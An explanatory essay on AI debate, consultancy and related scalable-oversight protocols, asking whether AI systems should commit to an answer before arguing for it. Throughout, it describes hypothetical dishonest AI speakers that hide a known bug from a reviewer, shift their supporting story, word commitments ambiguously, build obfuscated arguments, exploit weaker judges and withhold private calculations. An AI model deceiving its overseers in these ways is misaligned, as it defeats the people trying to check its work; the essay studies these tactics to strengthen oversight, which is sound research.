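# Should AI systems commit to an answer before arguing for it?

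## What it means for an AI to commit before it argues

Researchers who study how to supervise capable AI systems have proposed several procedures in which a system states an answer and then argues for it to a judge, the person or weaker model that decides which answer to accept. Stating the answer first is a form of precommitment, which means fixing an answer, claim or method in advance so that nobody can change it later without penalty.

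Suppose a company asks a language model whether a program that matches incoming payments to invoices is correct. The program is a few thousand lines long, and it has a bug that credits two payments to the same invoice when they have the same timestamp. The model answers that the program is correct. It must then persuade a reviewer who can read some of the functions and run a few tests, but who cannot check everything. The model may know about the bug and be hiding it, or it may have missed it. In either case, it will argue to the reviewer that the program is correct, because that is the answer it has committed to.

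### Why the judge knows less

Much of the training of language models relies on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the rater can recognise a good output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip, where a person who could never control the robot can still see whether it turned over. A rater can't judge the payments program just by watching it, because its flaw may be too subtle to find. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

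Using an AI as the rater does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to use a previous generation of model to judge the next one. The judge is then weaker than the system it grades, and the system can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Research on getting accurate supervision from a weaker overseer is called scalable oversight. The procedures below are all meant to make the stronger system do part of the judge's work.

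### Debate, consultancy and market making

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each receives a reward for winning. In the setup Irving and his co-authors describe, both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. One system might call the payments program correct while the other calls it faulty and points to the matching timestamps, which the first must then explain. After training, the developer can skip the debate and stop once the system has stated its answer, because the purpose of the arguing was to train that answer.

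In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues devised it as a comparison for debate. The judge and the single expert take turns, with the judge asking questions and deciding when to stop. The code review above is a consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that most ordinary chatbot use is too, since a person usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

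Market making, which Hubinger (2020) proposed in *AI safety via market making*, also uses two models, but neither is assigned a side. One predicts the judge's final view, and the other looks for arguments that would make the prediction wrong. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing. If the first model predicts that the reviewer will end up 90% sure of the program, the second has reason to point out the timestamp bug. If the prediction were 10%, it would do better to give the strongest defence of the program it could find.

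### Four questions about a commitment

"The AI commits to an answer" can describe arrangements that differ in who commits, to what, when, and whether the commitment can be withdrawn.

Judges, as well as speakers, commit to answers before the argument starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each judge chose between two statements and reported a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading any debate, then chose again afterwards. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by writing down a probability for each answer, visible to both debaters, and revised it every turn. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who finished at 90% on the correct answer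 lost about 0.15 points for that probability, and one who finished at 10% lost about 3.3. The opening probability did not affect the score, so a judge could abandon it without penalty, though a person may still feel attached to a number that others have seen.

A model can commit to its answer alone or also to the claims that support it. If it commits only to "yes, the program is correct", it can still change its reasons. If a reviewer asks about payments with matching timestamps, the model could reply that the program sorts them safely, and when the reviewer doubts that, say instead that the bank never sends two payments with the same timestamp. If it had also committed to its supporting claims, it would have had to pick one of these replies and stay with it.

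A commitment can also be to a method, and it is often made by the judge. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose, the claim under review stays the same while a person asks for details and checks them. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim only when the evidence crosses a threshold set beforehand. The person rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out. By committing to these rules, the person gives up the freedom to accept a claim because the model sounded convincing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the organiser checks one of its *J* requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/*J*, however eloquently the model defends it.

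A model's position can be fixed before or after it thinks about the question. When an experimenter assigns the model a side to argue, the position is fixed beforehand, and any private thinking that follows goes into how to argue. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model commits after reasoning but before arguing. In a role named Alice, it first writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes, usually before its answer. Neither the judge nor Alice's opponent, a critic named Bob, sees this text. Alice then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer, and Bob attacks it.

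A model's reasoning can appear before its answer on the page even when the answer was settled first. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) concerns language models that have settled on an answer before they start writing their reasoning. Each step may be sound, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) concerns diffusion language models, which can fill in a text out of order. Such a model can fix its final answer while the reasoning printed above it is still unresolved. Reasons that a model produces after its answer is fixed, and that did not lead to it, are post-hoc justification. A judge who sees only the text may be unable to distinguish them from the reasoning that led to the answer. This is why Zhang and colleagues want the person to check the content of an explanation but not to infer from it how the model reached its answer.

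Rules on withdrawing an answer range from a penalty to an outright ban. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters choosing a holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then drops Alaska for Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. They admit that the rule is unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They defend it on the grounds that they care about systems at the end of training, which they assume use the best arguments available. That assumption does not cover a half-trained system, which may well have good reason to change its mind.

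Other designs are stricter. Carro and colleagues instructed their debaters not to concede or abandon the statement they were defending. In one version of the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice can reply to Bob's criticism, but the judge still rules on her original answer, so she would gain nothing by admitting a mistake.

### Assigned and open roles

The experimenter decides which answer the AI must defend in an assigned role, while the AI chooses in an open role. Michael and colleagues assigned the roles, requiring the consultant to argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the expert is deliberately made dishonest. The even split also made the comparison with debate fair, since one of the two debaters always defends the wrong answer.

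Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that assigning the consultant an answer can make consultancy look artificially weak, because it forces the consultant to defend answers it would never have given. In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for, including the same thing, and hoped that training would lead both to tell the truth. For experiments, though, they named one player honest and the other a liar in advance. They reasoned that if the honest player wins against any liar, a system trained to play optimally would become honest.

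Protocols vary in how much choice they give an AI over the answer it argues for. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, define open consultancy, where the consultant picks its answer, and open debate, where one debater picks and the other is assigned the opposite side. But they ran only sessions with assigned answers, then kept those where the assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked the question directly, so the model never made a choice during a session. Elasky and colleagues let the models choose within the session. A proposer writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Neither can switch positions mid-round.

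When a coin toss decides the model's side, a reviewer can infer nothing about the payments program from the fact that the model is defending it. When the model chooses its own side, the choice is evidence about the program, and the quality of that evidence depends on the model's knowledge and goals.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a liar who cannot change the story is easier to catch. Without commitment, a liar can adapt a false answer to what has already been said, moving away from whatever the judge has just checked. In its strongest form, the hypothesis applies even to a skilled liar who faces an unexceptional judge and picks the most defensible falsehood before the argument begins. Commitment should still hurt this liar, who must choose without knowing what the questions will be, whereas an honest speaker loses little by being held to a true account. A system that expects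 its first answer to be binding also has reason to get that answer right before it speaks. All this depends on the claim Irving and colleagues put at the centre of debate, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

The opposing hypothesis is that a speaker who has taken a position stops looking for the truth and starts defending the position. Suppose the model honestly answered "yes" because it missed the timestamp bug, then found the bug while preparing its defence. It has more information about the program than anyone else in the conversation and is the most likely to find the error. But it earns its reward only if the reviewer accepts "yes", so it has every incentive to steer the reviewer to other parts of the program. If it had been free to revise its answer, finding the bug would have led it to the correct one. A stronger model defends the mistake better, and if training rewards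 the successful defence, the model learns to do the same next time. Zhang and colleagues cite the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who observe that people tend to be better at evaluating other people's arguments than at scrutinising their own. If models share this trait, a speaker that has committed to an answer is poorly placed to criticise it.

Both hypotheses could be true, since one concerns a speaker who knows the answer is false and the other a speaker who has made an honest mistake. But the same rule applies to both speakers, and the judge does not know which one is talking. Someone who favours commitment can reply that one-sided defence is harmless in a debate, because the opponent is there to find what the speaker leaves out. That reply holds only if the opponent finds the bug and the judge believes the opponent, and it does not apply to a consultancy, which has no opponent.

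### What would count as evidence

Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the obvious thing to measure. It needs a baseline because the judge may already have known the answer. For this baseline, Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's view beforehand, and Kenton and colleagues, in the 2024 experiments, had the judge model answer the question without help.

Accuracy can also hide false endorsements, cases where the judge accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a model reviews 100 programs and its answer is right for 90 of them. A judge who always agrees with the model scores 90% but falsely endorses all ten wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues guard against this by using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a score for the "correct" verdicts and a score for the "incorrect" verdicts. Each score combines how many of those verdicts were right with how many of the relevant cases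 the judge found. The judge who always agrees gets about 0.95 on the first, zero on the second, and 0.47 overall. They also explain that false endorsements do more damage in training than false rejections, because rejecting a good answer withholds a reward, while endorsing a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Another measure is the quality of the speaker's own answer, which is what users will experience if the developer discards the debate after training and keeps only the answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore track both how often Alice's final answer is correct in the 2026 experiments and how well the judge's verdicts match its correctness. Experiments with assigned roles cannot measure the first, because the speaker has no answer of its own.

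The cleanest test of the hypothesis about liars would keep the question, the liar and the judge the same and vary only whether the liar may change the false answer. If commitment helps, judges should endorse fewer false answers when the answer is fixed. A test of the hypothesis about defenders would need speakers who chose their own answers, sometimes wrongly, and would let only some of them withdraw those answers. If commitment does harm, the speakers who cannot withdraw should end with worse answers, and judges should accept more of their mistakes. Comparing debate with consultancy tests neither hypothesis directly, because it changes whether the speaker has an opponent but may not change whether the speaker can switch answers.

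## Why a fixed story is harder for a liar to defend

The few short statements in a debate can't cover everything that bears on a hard question, so the game that Irving and colleagues proposed can work only if the little the judge hears is good evidence about the rest.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes up to a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count that many primes. The rules therefore require Alice to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she says 41,538 and 36,962. If the total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too. Bob knows the true counts and points to the upper half. Alice divides that figure the same way, Bob points again, and after at most twenty divisions they disagree only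 about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests.

The possible lines of challenge form a tree with a million endpoints, and the judge follows only one line. That line is informative because Bob chose it. If Alice's total is wrong, some line leads to a false claim that the judge can catch, and Bob will take it. If Bob takes the best line he can find and still loses, there was probably no better one. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

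The method fails if Alice can take back what she has said. When Bob points to the upper half, she could reply that the two extra primes are in the lower half, and when he turns to the lower half, she could switch back. Her total would stay at 78,500, and Bob would never reach a number that the judge could test. Irving and colleagues therefore say that "agents which switch arguments admit defeat and lose." This rule keeps debates short, because a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's claims. The researchers worry that judges will find this unintuitive and keep believing a liar's persuasive point after seeing another of the liar's points refuted.

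### Who has to choose first

The same logic applies to the answer itself. Suppose the truth is A, the possible lies are B and C, and the honest player has time to reveal only one of two facts, x or y. If the honest player reveals x, the liar can make B look right but not C, and if the honest player reveals y, the reverse is true.

| | Liar defends B | Liar defends C |
|---|---|---|
| Honest player reveals x | Liar wins | Liar loses |
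| Honest player reveals y | Liar loses | Liar wins |

A liar who can wait for the honest player to choose x or y always wins, by defending B after x and C after y. With the same facts and the same judge, the liar always loses if he has to name the lie first, because the honest player can then answer B with y and C with x.

Let W(h, l) mean that lie l survives honest move h. The adaptive liar wins if ∀h ∃l W(h, l), meaning that for every honest move there is some lie that works. The committed liar needs ∃l ∀h W(h, l), a single lie that works against every honest move. The second condition implies the first, but the table shows that the reverse is false. Commitment therefore never helps a liar who plays perfectly, and sometimes it turns a win into a loss. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use the numerical version of this fact, max min ≤ min max,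 to show that whoever argues last has an advantage. They suggest testing whether reversing the order of argument changes the debaters' rewards a lot. If it does, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

Commitment helps only if the honest player learns what the liar has committed to in time to respond. If the liar chose B or C in secret, the honest player could do no better than pick x or y at random, and would catch the liar half the time. Commitment is also useless against a lie that nothing the honest player can reveal would expose, since the liar will pick that one. How often such lies exist is an empirical question, but in a small experiment with images of digits, Irving and colleagues found that the liar did much better when free to adapt.

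Many questions have only two possible answers, such as whether the payments program is correct. A liar then has only one false answer to give, so "some lie works against every move" and "for every move some lie works" mean the same thing, and fixing the answer in advance doesn't make the lie harder to defend.

A liar who has committed to the answer "yes, the program is correct" can still change the story that supports it. The liar can claim that the program sorts payments with matching timestamps safely, which the sorting function refutes, or that the bank never sends two payments with the same timestamp, which the bank's records refute. If the reviewer has time to check only the function or the records, the liar wins every time by defending the claim that the reviewer's evidence doesn't refute. On a yes-or-no question, commitment helps the judge only if it binds the liar to the supporting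 claims.

Kovařík and Carey expect this to favour honesty, because a debater who describes the world as it is stays consistent without extra effort. They imagine an argument over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim restricts what that debater can say next, until someone contradicts an earlier claim or says something specific enough for the judge to check. Their mathematical model doesn't capture this effect, because its debaters can only reveal true facts.

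### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Holding people to their supporting claims turned out to be difficult. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which human experts stood in for advanced AI systems. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early free-form debates were unreliable even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked questions to stall.

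The researchers then tried stricter formats, including precommitment, but dishonest debaters worded their commitments ambiguously. One claimed that when air escapes from an iceberg, the berg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air inside it, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part being challenged, and so could answer every challenge without changing the wording of the commitment.

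A debater can ask the opponent to clarify a claim, but by then the opponent knows which part is being challenged. Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't tailor its answer, just as a suspect can't fit a story to evidence the police haven't revealed. The questioner can ask the same thing several times and choose which answer to show the judge.

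In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask copies of the dishonest debater whether "displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice. If a copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says both, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and doesn't sink. If the copies disagree, the judge can see the contradiction.

Developers can save copies of a language model but not of a person, so one substitute was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed claim. The researchers thought cross-examination helped, but this was an impression from their own debates, and they had not run a controlled comparison. They also suspected cross-examination could make training unstable, because each debater would have an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies.

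In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from a class of problems called PSPACE to one called NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, debate can settle any PSPACE problem before a judge who can only do quick computations. Without cross-examination it can go no further, because a computer could search through every possible debate using little more memory than one transcript takes up. NEXP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check, but where the proof may be exponentially long. It includes all of PSPACE and probably much more.

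Suppose two debaters disagree about a long computation whose intermediate states are each too large to describe in the transcript. The liar can only describe the halfway state loosely, so the description may fit the first half of the computation on one reading and the second half on another. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the liar, saved at the start, for any single digit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, the liar has in effect written out the entire computation, and the honest debater can keep halving it to find the faulty step. If they don't, the judge sees the inconsistency. Cross-examination thus raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

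Mathematicians use a similar method when a checker questions two provers who can't communicate. According to *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025), the basic check assumes that the prover fixed the whole proof before hearing any question, but real provers hear the questions before settling on answers. The checker therefore gives a second prover only part of what it asked the first, and compares their answers.

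When a debater can't change the details, the judge has very little to check. In a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater writes out a full computation, the other names a place where it goes wrong, and the judge checks only that place. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) builds on this idea to show that for PSPACE problems, and slightly beyond, the number of things the judge must look up grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

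### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All of these protocols require the honest debater to know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in December 2020 that the honest debater often doesn't know. A dishonest debater could build what they called an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew to be wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests can prove that it has factors without finding them. A liar who says that it has none can claim that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the liar can keep dividing the range, and an honest debater who could always tell which claim was false could factor the number. The game is much like the one with the primes up to a million, except that Bob doesn't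 know which claim to challenge. Precommitment doesn't help him, because the liar's story never changes and cross-examination has no inconsistency to expose.

A liar can build such arguments with a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a related claim A that is as likely to be true as not, then asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. The liar defends each in the same way, and after ten rounds has 1,024 claims, one of which is false, without knowing which. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Barnes had run into the problem in the 2019 debates, while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong, because its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find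 the error.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest experts need them too. A liar can also respond to a sound argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's. The reply was that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only what the debaters could verify, which is far less than NEXP or even PSPACE.

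### Protocols that don't require anyone to find the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, states her answer and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. Apart from a small reward for agreeing with Bob's opening estimate, Alice is rewarded only when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors.

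Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Since Alice can't target the false part, the part she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats this at the next level, his estimate is off by about 0.01.

Alice can't withdraw her opening answer, but Bob now has to do much of the work of staying consistent. In each round the rules compare his new probabilities with his previous one, and Alice gains if she predicts how they conflict. The final round borrows from cross-examination by having a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supply the basic facts. For the proof to work, Alice must also commit to her whole strategy, not just her answer. Bob's winning strategy exists only once hers is fixed, because the proof constructs it by playing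 hers against itself. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

But some true answers lose under this protocol. Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the subclaims. A conclusion that rests on two-thirds of the published studies is stable, because many of them would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof in which every step must hold is unstable. If Bob gives each of a hundred independent steps a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

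Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, praised the technical work but said it didn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and rejecting both doesn't do that. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

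*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gets a stronger guarantee by having Alice commit to more. She states her answer, breaks it into subclaims, and answers every subclaim before Bob chooses one to examine. Say the question is whether most of 99 papers support a theory, and Alice says that 66 do. If the true number is below 50, at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any of them, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false one.

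This works only because Alice answered for all 66 papers in advance. If she could wait for Bob's choice, she would tell the truth about that paper and lie about others, just as the liar in the table waits to see x or y. Bob doesn't need to know which answers are lies, as long as Alice can't change them after he chooses.

If settling each paper's status takes another debate of the same kind, Bob's chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With three levels, he catches a lie at least one time in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss is enough to expose a liar, and about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a lying Alice. Checking every endpoint instead would mean examining almost a million claims.

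But if Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the theory, one false answer would change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him show instead that her argument is too sensitive, and if he does, she loses immediately. Like its predecessor, the protocol therefore rejects sensitive arguments even when they are right. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only query. Within that limit, their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

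All these theorems are about debaters who already play well, so they are little help in judging whether training produces such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) studies debaters who are still learning what convinces the judge. A Proposer must state a yes-or-no answer before arguing for it, and a Responder is supposed to argue against it. Both see the judge's verdict afterwards, but never the true answer.

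In one of the paper's examples, the same question comes up repeatedly, and the Proposer can choose between two arguments. The strong one leads the judge to the truth whatever the Responder says, while the weak one leads the judge to adopt whatever answer the Responder gives. Neither debater knows which argument is which. The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with both the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder then fails to object, the Proposer wins, has no reason to change anything, and repeats the wrong answer forever.

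A Responder might fail to object because of how its designers score it. If they minimise its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because a perfect Proposer would beat the Responder every time. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. The Responder then does best by contradicting the Proposer every time, and the expected number of wrong answers drops from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total. So making a system state its answer first gives the opponent something specific to challenge, but the opponent still needs a reason to challenge it.

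Better scoring doesn't always fix the problems with the adversarial format. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, well-motivated opponents can still be wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They also found that a few wrong verdicts by the judge can cause several times as many wrong answers.

### What the rule costs an honest debater

The rule against switching penalises a debater who has made an honest mistake. If Alice realises halfway through the holiday debate that Hawaii is better than Alaska, she loses by saying so, but may still win by defending Alaska. The judge can also end up with a worse holiday, because if Alice admits her mistake, the judge has to choose Bali even if both debaters now prefer Hawaii.

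An honest debater can also lose because of a mistake that doesn't change the answer. In the example with 99 papers, suppose Alice misread six of the 66 that she counted as supporting the theory. The other 60 are still a majority, so her conclusion is right. But Bob has a one in eleven chance of picking a paper she misread, and if he does, she loses the debate. Barnes and Christiano describe a debate about an iceberg in which the debater with the correct answer would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular step. To fix that step, the debater would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

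Some rules soften this. Barnes and colleagues let a debater concede an objection, which then becomes part of the debater's own argument. Barnes and Christiano later had debaters state probabilities and scored them on accuracy, because under a simple win-or-lose rule, a debater who claims 99.99% certainty would win 98 times out of 100 against one who honestly says 98%. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be answered with confidence. These rules let debaters correct a detail or admit doubt, but anyone who opened with the wrong answer still has to defend it or lose.

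## Whether an AI that picks its own side will pick the true one

An AI that chooses which answer to defend is less likely to defend a wrong one than an AI assigned a side at random. But a dishonest AI could deliberately choose a false answer. Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that developers can usually let the model choose anyway, even if it knows more than they do and is working against them, as long as they train it to be as convincing as possible.

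In ordinary consultancy, as Roger describes it, the developer assigns the model a side at random, and the model's reward is the probability the judge gives that side after reading the model's justification. To answer a new question after training, the developer again picks a random side, shows the judge the model's justification and follows the judge's verdict.

Open consultancy instead lets the model pick the side, then gives it the same reward for justifying that side. After training, the developer takes the model's pick as the answer, without a ruling from the judge. Roger points out that this is close to how companies already train chatbots on ratings, though their raters also reward things other than being convincing and have often seen the true answers to similar questions.

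### When the truth is easier to sell

The correct answer for the payments program with the timestamp bug is "faulty". Suppose the best case for "faulty" would leave the reviewer 80% sure that the program is faulty, and the best case for "it works" would leave the reviewer 60% sure that it works. Then the convincingness of the correct answer is *c_c* = 0.8, and that of the incorrect answer is *c_i* = 0.6. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations, and the reviewer hears only one side in each.

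A model with access to both numbers scores 0.8 by reporting the bug and 0.6 by hiding it, so training pushes it to report the bug even if it would otherwise hide it. In general, a speaker that maximises convincingness picks the true answer exactly when that answer can be argued more convincingly than the false one (*c_c* > *c_i*).

Ordinary consultancy does worse with the same numbers. A reviewer who accepts anything above 50% will accept whichever case the model makes and be right half the time. To be right every time, the reviewer would have to know that true answers to this kind of question usually reach 80%, and so reject a case that reaches only 60%. Open consultancy doesn't require this knowledge, because the model compares the two cases itself.

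Suppose instead that the bug takes three pages to explain, while "all 400 tests pass" takes one line. The best case for "faulty" reaches only 55%, and the best case for "it works" reaches 70%, so the model hides the bug every time. Ordinary consultancy, with a reviewer who accepts anything above 50%, is still right half the time. Roger concedes this advantage but says that a developer who knew the judge had no useful signal on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. But it is hard to know which questions these are, because the reviewer sees only the 70% case, which looks like an ordinary pass.

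If 90 questions out of 100 are like the first example and ten are like the second, open consultancy gets 90 right and ordinary consultancy about 50. But in each of open consultancy's ten errors, the AI endorses a false answer, and these errors occur on the questions where the false answer is easiest to argue for convincingly.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compare protocols by the gap between the logs of the two numbers, log *c_c* − log *c_i*, which is about 0.29 in the first example. They prefer this score to judge accuracy, and they illustrate why with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks its answer and the judge always believes it. On grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would look very accurate. But its score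 is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer the model argues for, and so the model has no reason to keep telling the truth.

Open consultancy can become OpenTrust if the judge learns from experience that the model usually picks the right side. The judge would then give every justification full marks, and training would stop rewarding truth over falsehood. Roger proposes that the judge score each justification as if somebody had picked the side at random. To train such a judge, he would use similar questions with known answers and assign the model random sides. The developer would therefore still need to assign sides when training the judge, even though the model chooses its own side during its own training.

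### Noisy judges and judges with blind spots

Roger claims that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate too, and he gives toy models to show how. In the first, the judge is very noisy. The correct answer scores 0.1 for persuasiveness on average and the incorrect answer −0.1, but each score varies with a standard deviation of 1. In a debate, the judge picks whichever answer scores higher, and is right only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, the speaker has to choose an answer before it knows the scores. It does best by choosing the one with the higher average, so it always chooses the correct answer.

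Roger describes the assumptions as somewhat unrealistic, and the result depends on all of them. One assumption is that the speaker can't predict the noise. If it could, it would choose the false answer in the 44% of cases where that answer scores higher, and open consultancy would do no better than debate. A more capable model will presumably predict its judge better.

The noise in the two scores must also be independent. If the judge is generous on some days and harsh on others, both scores rise and fall together, and comparing them cancels most of the noise. With a correlation of 0.99, debate would be right about 92% of the time. Roger also assumes that hearing the two cases together doesn't change how convincing either one is, which leaves out rebuttal, the main reason for holding a debate. And he assumes that the true answer has the higher average score. If the two averages were swapped,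 open consultancy would be wrong every time, while debate would still be right 44% of the time.

In the second toy model, the judge has a weakness that the speaker doesn't know about. The speaker supports its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, but the judge reads only Spanish, and only a small share of the texts, say 2%, are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the correct answer makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. In debate, the judge is right in the 2% of cases where it can read the quotation and in half of the rest, or 51% in all. In open consultancy, the speaker earns 0.51 on average for telling the truth and at most 0.50 for lying. It always tells the truth because it can't tell which texts the judge will understand.

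This result depends on the speaker not knowing the judge's weakness. A speaker that knew it would lose nothing by lying about the other 98% of texts, and if that speaker were deceptive, open consultancy could be right as little as 2% of the time.

Models don't necessarily choose the side they can argue best, either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that on subjective questions, models tended to pick the side the judge seemed to favour, based on a description of the judge, even though they were more persuasive when arguing for their own beliefs.

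### Thinking first and choosing afterwards

Roger's third toy model is about when the AI commits to an answer. In what he calls CoT-before open consultancy (CoT stands for chain of thought), the AI writes out its reasoning about the question and gives its answer only at the end.

His example is a complicated mathematical statement whose truth depends on a long computation with a result that is hard to guess. A more everyday example is whether a company's account ends the year in credit after 3,000 payments, refunds and currency conversions. Suppose the developer has assigned the model the answer "yes". If the model adds up the entries in front of the judge, half the time the total will be negative and prove the other side's case. It may do better to skip the calculation and point out that income was higher than spending in ten months out of twelve.

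Suppose a judge who sees a finished computation is 95% sure of its result, while a smooth argument without one leaves the judge 60% sure of the speaker's side. A speaker with an assigned side that shows its computation earns 0.95 when the result supports that side, which is half the time, and 0.05 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.50. A smooth argument earns 0.60, so the speaker does better by skipping the computation. A speaker that computes first and then picks its side earns 0.95 every time.

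Roger says that a speaker with an assigned side should never begin a computation like this without knowing where it will lead. That is a little too strong, since the speaker would do better to gamble on the computation if the smooth argument were worth only 0.40. But a model that is more persuasive without the computation has less reason to do it when somebody else has chosen its side.

The judge can encourage the model to think before committing to an answer. Roger suggests that starting on a line of reasoning that could go either way might count as a sign of good faith. This sign is weak if the model already knows the answer, because it can write what looks like an open inquiry that leads to a conclusion it has already reached.

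This incentive applies to reasoning that the judge can see. A speaker with an assigned side and a private scratchpad can do the calculation there and show it only when it supports that side. It then earns 0.95 half the time and 0.60 the other half, about 0.78 on average. If the speaker withholds the calculation in an ordinary consultancy, the judge doesn't see it, but in a debate the opponent can do the same calculation and show it. Roger therefore expected thinking first to help most when the model has no secret scratchpad.

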